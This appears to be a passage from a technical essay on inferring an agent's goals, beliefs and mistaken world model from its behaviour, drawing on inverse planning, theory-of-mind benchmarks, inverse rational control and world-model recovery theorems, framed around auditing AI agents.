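The probability of the leading hypothesis has halved because the auditor thought of another reason to turn left, even though the robot has done nothing new. The turn also gives no evidence about where a robot looking for the charger thinks the badge is, because that belief doesn't affect its route. If such a robot is equally likely to think the badge is in either room, the overall probability that the robot thinks the badge is on the left is about 0.73.

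The two remaining hypotheses predict the same route down the left corridor, so watching the robot go further won't distinguish them. They predict different behaviour once the robot can see into the room. Suppose the charger is there and the badge is not. A robot that came for the badge should turn back, and one that came for the charger should go in. If the right action is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and β is still 4, then turning back raises the probability that the robot wanted the badge and expected it on the left to 0.94. Going in raises the probability of the charger hypothesis to 0.98. An auditor who controls the building can create this test by removing the badge beforehand. If the robot turns back, this also shows that it falsely believed the badge was in the room until it saw inside.

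For a longer series of actions, the auditor repeats the calculation at every step. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, use a formula that comes to this:

P(g, b₀, …, bₜ | s, a) ∝ P(g) P(b₀) × Πₖ π(aₖ | g, bₖ) P(bₖ | bₖ₋₁, sₖ)

The left side is the joint posterior, the probability of a goal g and a history of beliefs b₀ to bₜ given the observed states s and actions a. P(g) and P(b₀) are the priors. The product runs over the steps k from 1 to t. At each step, π is the probability that an agent with that goal and belief would act as it did, given for instance by the softmax, and the last factor is the probability that the agent's previous belief would change into its current one in that state. To find the probability of a belief alone, the auditor sums the joint posterior over all goals.

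### The food-truck experiments

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared this calculation with human judgements. Participants watched animations of a student leaving his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks sometimes come to campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears in the animation.

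The researchers made 78 animations by varying the buildings, the starting point, the trucks present and the path. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The researchers then ran inverse planning on the same scenes, using roughly equal priors over a grid of preferences and initial beliefs, a small penalty for each step, and the value of β that best fitted the ratings.

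They also tested three simpler models. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are. In another, walking takes him no effort. The third leaves out goals and beliefs and predicts the ratings from whether the student moved towards each truck or towards an alternative. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

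| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The result for walking without a penalty shows how much belief inference relies on actions being penalized. If a detour carries no penalty, the student may as well look behind the building even if he expects to find nothing there, so the detour is hardly evidence of what he expected. The same problem could arise with a software agent that isn't penalized for opening extra files.

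The last row weakens the case for inverse planning, because a rule about movement matched the belief ratings almost as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues point out that the rule needed ten weights fitted to the ratings and that its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. A second experiment supports inverse planning more strongly. In it, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for lunch among three food carts and had to work out where each cart was. They knew which carts the person preferred and that the person's two favourites might be closed. If the person looks at the north spot, walks on to look at the west spot and then returns north, the favourite cart is probably in the west and closed, and the second favourite is in the north. Inverse planning's predictions correlated with these judgements at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule, even though that rule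 had 48 fitted weights.

In the first experiment, the full model predicted people's ratings of desires better than their ratings of beliefs. Baker and colleagues, who first reported these animations in a 2011 paper, found the same gap and offered a reason. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows so directly what she believes is in it. The high figure for desires slightly overstates how well the model did, though, because people's ratings of desires depended almost entirely on which of seven broad types of scene they were watching. Within a type, the model's finer predictions had no detectable relation to those ratings. Its finer predictions for beliefs did carry some information about people's ratings.

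For an auditor, the main limitation is that these correlations measure the model's agreement with human observers. They don't measure whether it infers beliefs correctly, because the animated student had none. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, a model could match human judgement closely and share its mistakes.

The researchers also left out of the 2017 analysis five animations in which the student takes a longer route than necessary to look at the hidden spot. No belief or preference in the model makes that sensible. The 2011 analysis included such paths, and they produced most of the largest mismatches between the model and the participants. An auditor can't exclude odd behaviour, because it may be the reason for the audit.

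### Using language models to estimate the probabilities

The food-truck world is small enough for a program to enumerate every arrangement of trucks and compute the value of every step. That isn't feasible when the agent is a person searching a furnished flat, so recent systems keep the structure of inverse planning but use a language model to estimate how likely each action would be.

Jin and colleagues took this approach in 2024 and built MMToM-QA, a benchmark of 600 questions and 134 videos, to test it. Each video shows a simulated person looking for things at home and comes with a written description of the scene. Every question offers two statements about the person's goal or belief, one clearly more likely than the other. In one example, the viewer is told to assume that Jennifer has been looking for a cupcake. She is about to open a cabinet that holds crisps, a remote control and a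 bottle of wine. The right answer is that she thinks there is a cupcake inside.

Their system, BIP-ALM, converts the video and text into a list of facts and actions. It tracks where the person could still believe the object to be, removing places as the person looks inside them. A language model fine-tuned on simulated household activity then estimates how likely the person's actions are under each of the two answers. The better version of BIP-ALM got 76.7% of the questions right, compared with 93.0% for people and 44.0% for GPT-4V, which answered the questions directly. On questions where the person's belief is false, like the one about Jennifer, BIP-ALM scored between 68% and 69%. GPT-4V scored 13%, apparently because it confused what the person believed with what was really in the cabinet.

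Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, kept the same formula and improved the estimates of how likely each action is. A large language model encodes more knowledge about the world, but a small one is easier to fine-tune on the household data. To combine them, their planner multiplies the large model's probability for each action by the ratio of the small model's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the large model assigns 50% each to opening the cabinet and walking to the fridge. If fine-tuning raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 30% to 60%, the combined probability is about 78%.

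The planner scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA with a 405-billion-parameter model. The same model scored 69.4% without this correction, and a fine-tuned small model of the same family scored 75.7%. The planner did about as well when Zhang and colleagues moved the stories from a modern flat to settings such as a medieval castle or outer space, so it had learned more than the layout of the training flats.

Both systems need a person to decide in advance which mental variables matter. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves that decision to a language model as well. The language model reads the story, picks out the facts and actions, and proposes a first set of variables, such as what the character saw and what she believes. It then suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program discards unlikely values and applies Bayes' rule to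 the rest.

If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM changes the model. One of its examples is Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange a bouquet with them. The first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, and it gives a 50% chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. The program then adds her goal and her action, so that her using the roses can count as evidence. It can also bring in earlier events from the story. To decide whether a change is worth making, AutoToM calculates

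U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain, and α is a small charge for each variable. The program makes a change to the variables only if it raises U.

Using GPT-4o, AutoToM averaged 82.4% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, including 83.0% on MMToM-QA. GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best reasoning model in the comparison, averaged 74.2%. When given written captions of the food-truck animations, AutoToM produced answers that correlated with human judgements at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, close to the hand-built model's results. GPT-4o's confidence ratings for beliefs had almost no relation to people's.

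The systems in these comparisons are now well behind the best current systems. In 2026 Wizwand, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed the system UserHarness at 98.5% on MMToM-QA, above the human score of 93.0%.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can audit an AI agent. These benchmarks use depicted characters, most of them invented or simulated to behave like people. Their creators know the right answers because they wrote the stories or programmed the characters. The format also removes much of the difficulty. MMToM-QA's belief questions specify what the person is looking for, so the system never has to choose between the badge and the charger. That may be why people and the 2025 planner both did better on its belief questions than on its goal questions, the reverse of the pattern in the food-truck study. And because every question lists the possible answers, the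 system can't fail by overlooking the true one.

AutoToM's household test comes closer to watching an agent at work. A helper program observed another simulated agent doing chores, inferred its goal step by step and joined in. The speedup was 27.7% with AutoToM, against 6.8% when GPT-4o inferred the goals directly. But the test concerned the agent's goals and did not check what it believed.

### Where the inference goes wrong

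An auditor who leaves out the true explanation will still get probabilities that add up to one, as the badge example showed with the charger. If the auditor also considered a robot that turns left at every junction, and gave that hypothesis an equal prior, the probability that the robot wants the badge and expects it on the left would fall to 0.32. A sensible precaution is to check whether any hypothesis on the list makes the behaviour likely, which would have flagged the five strange food-truck paths. It wouldn't have helped here, because the left turn already had a probability of 0.96 under the badge hypothesis.

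AutoToM's rule for changing its models can make this mistake more likely because it favors certainty, and an auditor sometimes needs a model that gives less certain answers. Suppose AutoToM starts by assuming that the robot wants the badge, and assigns a 96% probability to the robot expecting the badge on the left. Allowing for other goals, including the charger, would lower that probability to 73%. AutoToM would reject this change because it would raise the entropy and add a penalty for the extra variable.

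Mistakes about what the agent has seen can be just as misleading. In the badge test, going into the left room favours the charger over a mistaken search for the badge by about 56 to 1 if the robot notices that the badge is missing. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't notice, the odds fall to about 9 to 1, because a robot that still expects to find the badge would also go in. The 2011 food-truck model included a similar chance of failing to notice, and 10% was the value that fitted best. Participants in those experiments could see the student's field of view on the screen. With a software agent, an auditor can often log every input, but the log doesn't show which parts of a long document affected the agent's later choices.

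The computation required limits how many explanations an auditor can consider. The 2011 model allowed seven levels of preference for each of three trucks, which makes 343 combinations, and the researchers had to solve a planning problem for each. Ten trucks would make about 282 million combinations. Exact planning for an agent with a partial view is intractable in general, although Baker and colleagues note that approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states.

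Language models avoid much of this planning, but their estimates can be wrong, and the errors multiply. Jin and colleagues report that their language model sometimes misestimated how likely an action was because its own planning was poor. The videos in MMToM-QA contain 36 actions on average. If a language model overstated the relative probability of each action under one hypothesis by 10%, the odds after 36 actions would be wrong by a factor of about 31. In an audit, a language model that has learned how people search a kitchen may also be bad at predicting what an AI agent would do in a company's file system.

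These calculations also assume a particular kind of planner. If β in the badge example is 1 instead of 4, so that the robot chooses much less reliably, the left turn raises the two-hypothesis probability from 0.5 to only 0.69. An auditor can estimate β from tasks where the robot's goal and beliefs are already known, but the estimate applies to the new task only if the robot plans equally well there. The tennis study showed that assumptions about how far ahead an agent plans can matter as much.

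The auditor has also assumed that the robot knows the building's layout. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the left corridor leads to the right-hand room. If it thinks the badge is in that room, it turns left. The auditor, who is considering only the two badge hypotheses, then becomes 96% sure that the robot thinks the badge is on the left.

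## Estimating an agent's mistaken model of how the world works

An agent that plans well can still look incompetent if it is wrong about how its world works, such as where corridors lead or how something it can't see changes over time.

Suppose a delivery robot has to get to the third floor. The ramp takes 5 minutes. The lift takes 1 minute if it comes when called, but if it doesn't, the robot has to go a long way round and the trip takes 11 minutes. The lift comes 90% of the time, so a trip by lift takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 minutes on average. Yet the robot takes the ramp on eight trips out of ten. It may be planning badly, or it may believe that the lift comes less often than it does. If it believes the lift comes only 40% of the time, it expects the lift trip to take 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7 minutes, which makes the ramp the better choice.

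If the robot only wants to save time, the auditor can estimate its belief about the lift's reliability from the ten trips. Each possible belief gives an expected time for the lift trip, and the softmax rule converts the difference between that time and the ramp's into a probability of taking the ramp. With β at 1 per minute, a robot that knew the true figure of 90% would take the ramp on about 5% of its trips. A robot that believed the figure was 60% would find the two routes equally good and take the ramp half the time. The best estimate is 46%, because a robot with that belief would take the ramp on 80% of its trips, as the auditor observed. The ten trips are about 7 times as likely if the robot believes 46% as if it believes 60%, and about 300 million times as likely as if it believes 90%. Carelessness is a poorer explanation, because even a robot that chose at random would take the ramp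 only half the time.

### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists developed a general version of this calculation because laboratory animals often do worse at a task than they could. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) assumes that an animal takes the best actions according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. It also assumes that the animal knows the task's structure but may be wrong about its numerical values. For example, the animal may know that food appears at a constant rate but overestimate that rate. This leaves a short list of unknown parameters, θ, containing the rates the animal assumes and the rewards and penalties it cares about. A second list, φ, contains the real task's parameters, which the experimenters know because they built the task.

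To find θ, the researchers start with a guess and solve the decision problem that an agent with those parameters would face. The agent can't see the whole state, so they treat its belief about the state as the state and calculate the value of each action at each belief. They then score the guess by how probable it makes the observed actions. Since they can't see the agent's beliefs, they use expectation-maximization, which alternates between working out which sequences of beliefs could have produced the actions, given the current θ, and changing θ to make the whole record more probable. The score rises with each round until it reaches a peak, which may not be the highest one.

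Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and the box's colour gives an unreliable hint about whether there is any inside. The animal gets a reward of 1 for each unit of food and 0.2 for staying in the middle to groom. Pressing the button that opens a box subtracts 0.3 from its reward, and walking from one box to the other subtracts 0.4. At the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step when there is none, and disappears with probability 0.05 when there is some. The researchers made the animal assume 0.2 and 0.1 instead, and gave it similar mistakes about the second box and the colours.

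Once the researchers have estimated θ, they can also estimate what the animal believes at each moment. When it presses the button, its belief that there is food in that box drops to zero, because it has either eaten the food or found none. If we ignore the colours, an animal with the wrong rates is too optimistic two steps later, believing there is a 34% chance of food when the true chance is 27%. If it stays away long enough, it becomes too pessimistic, and its belief levels off at 67% while the true chance approaches 75%.

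From 5,000 time steps, Wu and colleagues recovered parameters close to those they had given the animal, and the beliefs they inferred correlated strongly with its actual beliefs. The remaining errors had partly offsetting effects on behaviour, because an animal presses the button more if it expects food to appear more often and less if the penalty for pressing is higher. When the researchers built a second animal from the estimated parameters, it divided its time between locations much as the first had and waited similar intervals between presses. Two animals with somewhat different beliefs and penalties can therefore behave alike on this task, so a close match in behaviour doesn't show that each parameter is right.

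### Catching fireflies

As with the food trucks, solving a new decision problem for every guess becomes impractical in larger tasks. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, do most of the computation in advance. They train neural networks on many versions of a task, with each version's parameters as an extra input, so that the same networks can act as the best agent for any version. Xaq Pitkow, interviewed in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), describes the result as a family of artificial agents, each with the best policy for a different world. The researchers give all of them the animal's task and see which one behaves most like the animal.

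Their test comes from an existing neuroscience experiment in virtual reality. A target called a firefly flashes briefly somewhere on the ground, and the agent has to steer to the spot and stop there. It has no landmarks, so it must keep track of its position from its own movements. In the simplest version it moves along a line and gets no visual information at all. Its belief about its position then has a mean μ and a variance σ², which it updates at each step:

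μ′ = μ + g × a  and  σ′² = σ² + σ₀²

Here a is the action, g is how far the agent thinks one push moves it, and σ₀ is how much uncertainty it thinks each step adds. Suppose the firefly is 10 metres away and each push moves the agent 1 metre, but the agent thinks it moves 1.25 metres. After eight pushes it believes it has arrived, and it stops 2 metres short. To an observer who knows only the true distance per push, the agent looks like it gave up early.

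In the one-dimensional test, almost all the true parameters fell within the 95% confidence intervals. In two dimensions, with continuous steering and noisy vision, the estimates of the agent's beliefs closely matched its actual beliefs. In a later paper with the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) account more fully for an outsider not knowing what the agent saw. Their program draws 50 samples of what the agent might have seen and averages over them. They recovered the parameters accurately from 500 fireflies, with roughly 5 to 15 time points for each. This is a realistic amount of data, since animals repeat the task hundreds of times. The estimates improved with more data.

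These tests ran the search under ideal conditions. The simulated agents came from the same family that the program searched, so one of the candidates was bound to be right. Daptardar and colleagues warn that with real data, a good fit doesn't show that the agent belongs to that family.

### Separating the agent's model from the real one

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, take on a harder problem, in which the observer doesn't know the real dynamics either. There are three unknowns: the agent's reward function R, the transition probabilities P_A that it believes in, and the real transition probabilities P. The logarithm of the probability of the whole record, apart from where each run starts, is a sum over time steps:

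Σ [log π(a | s; R, P_A) + log P(s′ | s, a)]

The first term covers what the agent chose, which depends on its rewards and beliefs, while the second covers what happened next, which depends only on the real world.

An agent's choices can provide information about places it never goes. Herman and colleagues used maps made from satellite images, where an agent had to cross open ground and forest to reach a goal. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in the forest. If an agent takes a long detour around the forest, that is some evidence that moving through it is unreliable, even if nobody has seen the agent try. Their algorithm used this evidence to learn the rewards and the 45 parameters of the transition model from fewer demonstrations than two existing methods needed. Its estimates also transferred better to a second map.

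But Herman and colleagues didn't test a mistaken agent, because they assumed that the agent knew the true dynamics. Its believed dynamics, P_A, were therefore the same as the true dynamics, P, and the observed outcomes could help to identify its beliefs. If the agent may be wrong, the outcomes are evidence only about P. The observer has to infer both the reward, R, and P_A from the agent's choices, and many combinations may fit.

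Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, make this easier by first watching the agent do tasks whose rewards they know. They can't learn its model in the usual way, by recording what followed each action, because the outcomes it expected may never have happened. Instead, they look for one transition model T and a set of action values Qᵢ for each task i that satisfy

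Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, γ discounts the future, and Vᵢ(s′) summarises the values of the actions available in s′. Through the softmax rule, the Q values also determine how probable each observed action was. The algorithm searches for the T that makes the actions most probable while keeping the two sides of the equation nearly equal. Each task has its own rewards and Q values, but all of them share T.

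One task isn't enough to infer the agent's model, because a useless answer may fit, such as that the agent believes every action will take it to the target. Several targets rule this answer out, since the same action can't lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues can also require that each action's believed effects match the real effects of some available action, which suits a user who has mixed up the buttons. In simulations, this requirement helped when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but had varying effects when the mix-up changed from place to place.

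In another simulation, a user had to steer a dot to a target with keys that controlled its acceleration. The user believed that the keys controlled its speed directly and that the dot had no inertia, so the dot swung back and forth around the target or went out of bounds. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs from 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets.

Reddy and colleagues then used the model learned from the earlier tasks to infer unknown rewards. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm got the rewards wrong when it assumed that a user with mixed-up buttons knew what each button did, but got them right when it used the learned model. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated the rewards and the false beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. That fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour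 alone can't separate an agent's rewards from its mistakes.

### The Lunar Lander study

To test the method on people, Reddy and colleagues had 12 participants play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. The nine landing sites served as nine tasks with known rewards. The researchers compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which the players' actions made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters, and the players acted as if the game were slower than it was.

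A program used this finding to help the players. It calculated where the player's action would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, then chose the action that would take it there in the real one. The rate of successful landings rose significantly and the crash rate fell significantly (p < 0.0001 for both). Players also went from 18 actions a minute to 84. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

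Reddy and colleagues say these results give them confidence in the inferred model, but I think they are weak evidence about what the players believed. Someone who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft falls but can't react in time will also play as if the game were slower. The program reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help that person too. The researchers also inferred the same model for each participant as for the earlier participants pooled together, but this may reflect the limits of human reaction time rather than a shared misconception. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who understand the real physics perfectly might plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much computation.

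An experiment that let players advance the game one frame at a time could help separate these explanations. Slow reactions would no longer matter, and players would have more time to plan. Players who really underestimated gravity should still fire the engine too late.

### What else can look like a false belief

The delivery robot shows why an auditor needs to change the task to test a fitted belief. The robot may think the lift comes only 46% of the time. It may know the lift comes 90% of the time but dislike using it as much as an extra 4.4 minutes of travel. Or it may have a habit of taking the ramp on eight trips out of ten, however long each route takes. All three explanations make the robot equally likely to take the ramp on the next trip, so predicting more trips of the same kind can't distinguish them. The auditor could instead lengthen the ramp, or open a shortcut that saves time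 when the lift doesn't come, and make sure the robot knows about the change.

| Explanation | Original task | Ramp takes 8 minutes | Failed lift trip takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the lift comes 46% of the time | 80% | 17% | 21% |
| Knows the true figure but dislikes the lift | 80% | 17% | 71% |
| Takes the ramp out of habit | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Each percentage is the chance that the robot takes the ramp. Lengthening the ramp reveals the habit but doesn't distinguish the false belief from the dislike. The shortcut does distinguish them, because it has a much larger effect on a robot that expects the lift to fail.

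Some planning errors would pass both tests. If the robot has a correct record of the lift's reliability, but its planner always inflates the chance of failure to 54%, it will make the same choices as the robot with the false belief in every column. On the "as if" notion of belief, the two robots believe the same thing for the purpose of choosing a route, but better data about the lift would fix only the robot with the false belief. An auditor could try this by showing the robot a log of a thousand lift calls and checking whether its route changes.

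Memory errors need a different test. An agent that stops 2 metres short of a firefly may have misjudged its own speed, or it may have forgotten how far away the flash was. A longer delay between the flash and the start should increase the error if the agent's memory fades, but not if it has only misjudged its speed.

The agent may also know something that the auditor doesn't. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to influences that the person can see and the researcher can't. For example, the robot may take the ramp when it sees a queue at the lift. An auditor who doesn't record the queues will wrongly conclude that the robot has a false belief about the lift.

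Experiments on people and animals show how hard it is to rule out such alternatives. In *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, participants tracked a hidden state that sometimes reversed. In one of two conditions they relied more on their prior beliefs, as if they thought reversals were rarer. The researchers considered whether these participants instead trusted the evidence less, forgot some of it or filtered out whatever contradicted their earlier choices. They rejected the first and third explanations partly because participants were equally sensitive to the evidence in both conditions, and they found no sign of forgetting within a sequence. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied monkeys using a brain-machine interface and found that mistaken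 internal models explained roughly 65% of the animals' movement errors, leaving about a third for other causes. They also had recordings of neural activity, which a black-box audit lacks.

### Artificial agents

Researchers have mostly applied these estimators to people, animals and agents simulated for the purpose. One exception is the work behind *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), which applies inverse rational control to a foraging task. Pitkow reports that the team trained an artificial neural network to forage, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then found the properties of the network's activity that implemented them. This let them check the inferred beliefs against the network's activity, not only its behaviour.

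There appears to be no published equivalent from 2025 or 2026 for language-model agents. One obstacle is that such an agent could be wrong about many things. Inverse reinforcement learning has been used to estimate rewards at very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for the believed dynamics in their continuous tasks, and say that using more would require better ways to constrain the estimate. An auditor of an agent that works in a company's file system would have to choose in advance a few rules the agent might have misunderstood, and be able to compute the best policy under each misunderstanding.

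Small, purpose-built tasks are more manageable. An auditor could give the agent a fast tool that fails at a known rate and a slow one that always works, then vary how serious a failure is and estimate the failure rate the agent's choices imply. This is the lift problem again, and the auditor would still have to check that the agent cares about saving time.

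## Recovering a world model from success at many goals

An auditor doesn't have to list possible misunderstandings in advance if the agent can pursue many different goals. With the method of Richens and colleagues from the first section, the auditor gives the agent a series of choices between two goals and works out the transition probabilities from the point where the agent switches from one goal to the other. The method requires an assumption about how well the agent performs, but not a theory of how it plans.

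The environment is modelled as a controlled Markov process, which is the decision process from the first section without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other, though it may take many attempts. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action.

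A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence that the agent has to complete in order. A composite goal offers several sequences, and the agent only has to complete one. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This goal has two possible sequences, one for each order. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence, which here is three. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate from the first section.

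### Ten pushes on a sticky door

Suppose an office robot sometimes has to push open a sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes. To find that figure from the robot's choices, an auditor can set it a goal that it can meet in two ways. The robot starts with either a push or some other action, such as sounding its horn, then goes to the door and tries it ten times. If it started with a push, it meets the goal when the door opens at most k times. If it started with the other action, it meets the goal when the door opens more than k times. The first action only registers the choice and doesn't count as a try.

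The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative. If p is the chance that a push opens the door, the chance of exactly r openings in n tries is

[n! / (r! (n − r)!)] × pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

The assumptions about the environment make this formula exact. The robot can always get back to the door for another try, and each push has the same chance of working whatever happened before. With ten tries and p = 0.3, the choices look like this:

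| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Optimal choice | Allowed if δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | More than 1 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | More than 2 | Either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | At most 3 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | At most 4 | At most 4 |

As the auditor raises k, an optimal robot switches from the horn to the push at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.3. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of n × p.

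A less competent robot may switch early. When k is 2, the best possible robot succeeds 61.7% of the time, so a robot with δ = 0.4 has to succeed at least 0.6 × 61.7% = 37.0% of the time. "At most 2" succeeds 38.3% of the time, which is enough, so the robot may switch there and the estimate falls to 0.2. It has to switch by k = 3, because "more than 3" succeeds only 35.0% of the time and the minimum there is 39.0%.

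The auditor needs only the robot's first action in each case. The robot doesn't have to go to the door, and the auditor doesn't have to know anything about the door beforehand.

### How accurate the estimate is

The main theorem of Richens and colleagues limits the error for every transition in the environment. If N is the greatest depth at which the agent has failure rate δ, P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

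|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try at the door uses up two steps of depth, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the opening action adds another. Ten tries therefore make a goal of depth 21, and n tries make a goal of depth 2n + 1. For the sticky door, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 if the robot is optimal and 0.187 if δ is 0.4. The actual errors in the example were 0 and 0.1. When δ is small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster than this formula suggests, roughly as δ/√N plus 1/N. (The proof of that result, like the published pseudocode, subtracts a half from the switching point before dividing. This makes little difference when there are many tries, but with ten it gives 0.25 instead of 0.3.)

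Even a poor agent reveals a lot if its success rate, relative to the best possible agent's, doesn't fall as goals get deeper. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 for the sticky door, the auditor needs 84 tries if the agent is optimal. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, 840 tries are enough. But few agents are likely to keep the same relative success rate. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent looks only at the current state and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below one, some goal is deep enough that the agent exceeds it. Small faults compound, so an agent that is 95% as good as possible at one step, and must repeat it 100 times, succeeds about 0.6% as often as the best agent.

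Detecting rare events also requires deep goals. If something happens on 1% of tries, an optimal agent asked to choose between "never" and "at least once" will choose "never" when there are fewer than 69 tries, just as it would if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent with limited depth or some failures may not need to learn about unlikely transitions. An auditor worried about a rare but disastrous side effect should therefore not take a recovered probability of zero at face value.

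The number of questions grows quickly with the size of the environment. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate. With ten tries, asking about every k from 1 to 10 would take 20,000 questions. A binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range each time, needs 4 questions per transition, or 8,000 in all. If each action can lead to only five states, starting at k = 1 and stopping at the switch takes about 2,500 questions, because most transitions are impossible and take one question each. With 1,000 tries, the binary search needs far fewer questions, 20,000 against roughly 100,000.

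### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm, whose goals are easier to write down, on a randomly generated world of this size in which each action led to at most five states. For the sticky door, the auditor first finds that the robot would rather aim for the door to stay shut than to open. The auditor then offers it a choice between ten failures in a row and k openings in a row. The probability of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The probability is 9% for two openings in a row and 2.7% for three, so an optimal robot switches to the failures at k = 3. Solving p^2.5 = (1 − p)^10, where 2.5 is the switching point minus a half, gives an estimate of 0.28 for p, the probability that the door opens.

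The agents in the experiment learned the transition probabilities from a record of random actions, then used their estimates to plan as well as they could. The records ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, and the researchers trained ten agents for each length. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for three of these lengths.

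| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

At every record length and every depth, the agents failed some goals completely. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The algorithm still worked well for agents that did well on average. Agents with more experience could keep their average failure rate at 4% for deeper goals, and the average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as in the theorem.

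For any one group of agents, however, the error stops falling after a certain depth, probably because the agents' own beliefs were wrong by about that much. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. With 500 steps, there are only about 5 tries and the typical error is about 0.13. Both figures are close to the errors at depth 600. If this is right, the algorithm was recovering what the agents believed, including their mistakes, and deeper goals only made it more accurate about those beliefs.

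The experiment was an easy test in one respect, because the researchers gave the agents an explicit world model and a planner that used it correctly, so there was certainly a model to find. The experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm would work on an agent that learned habits directly from reward, which is the kind of agent for which the theorem is surprising.

### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

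The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth one, and Richens and colleagues show that no algorithm could fix this for goals about the next state. Suppose an agent only has to choose the action most likely to put it in some target state, or set of states, at the next step. Even if it always chooses correctly, its choices don't narrow down any transition probability.

The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Suppose the robot can push the door with its left arm or its right arm, and both work equally well. Either choice is then optimal, whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so an auditor who can't rule out such a world can't rule out any value for the probability. In other worlds, the robot's choice shows which arm is at least as likely to work, but not how likely either arm is to work. Goals that involve repeated tries do reveal this, because the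 robot has to compare the number of openings with a number chosen by the auditor.

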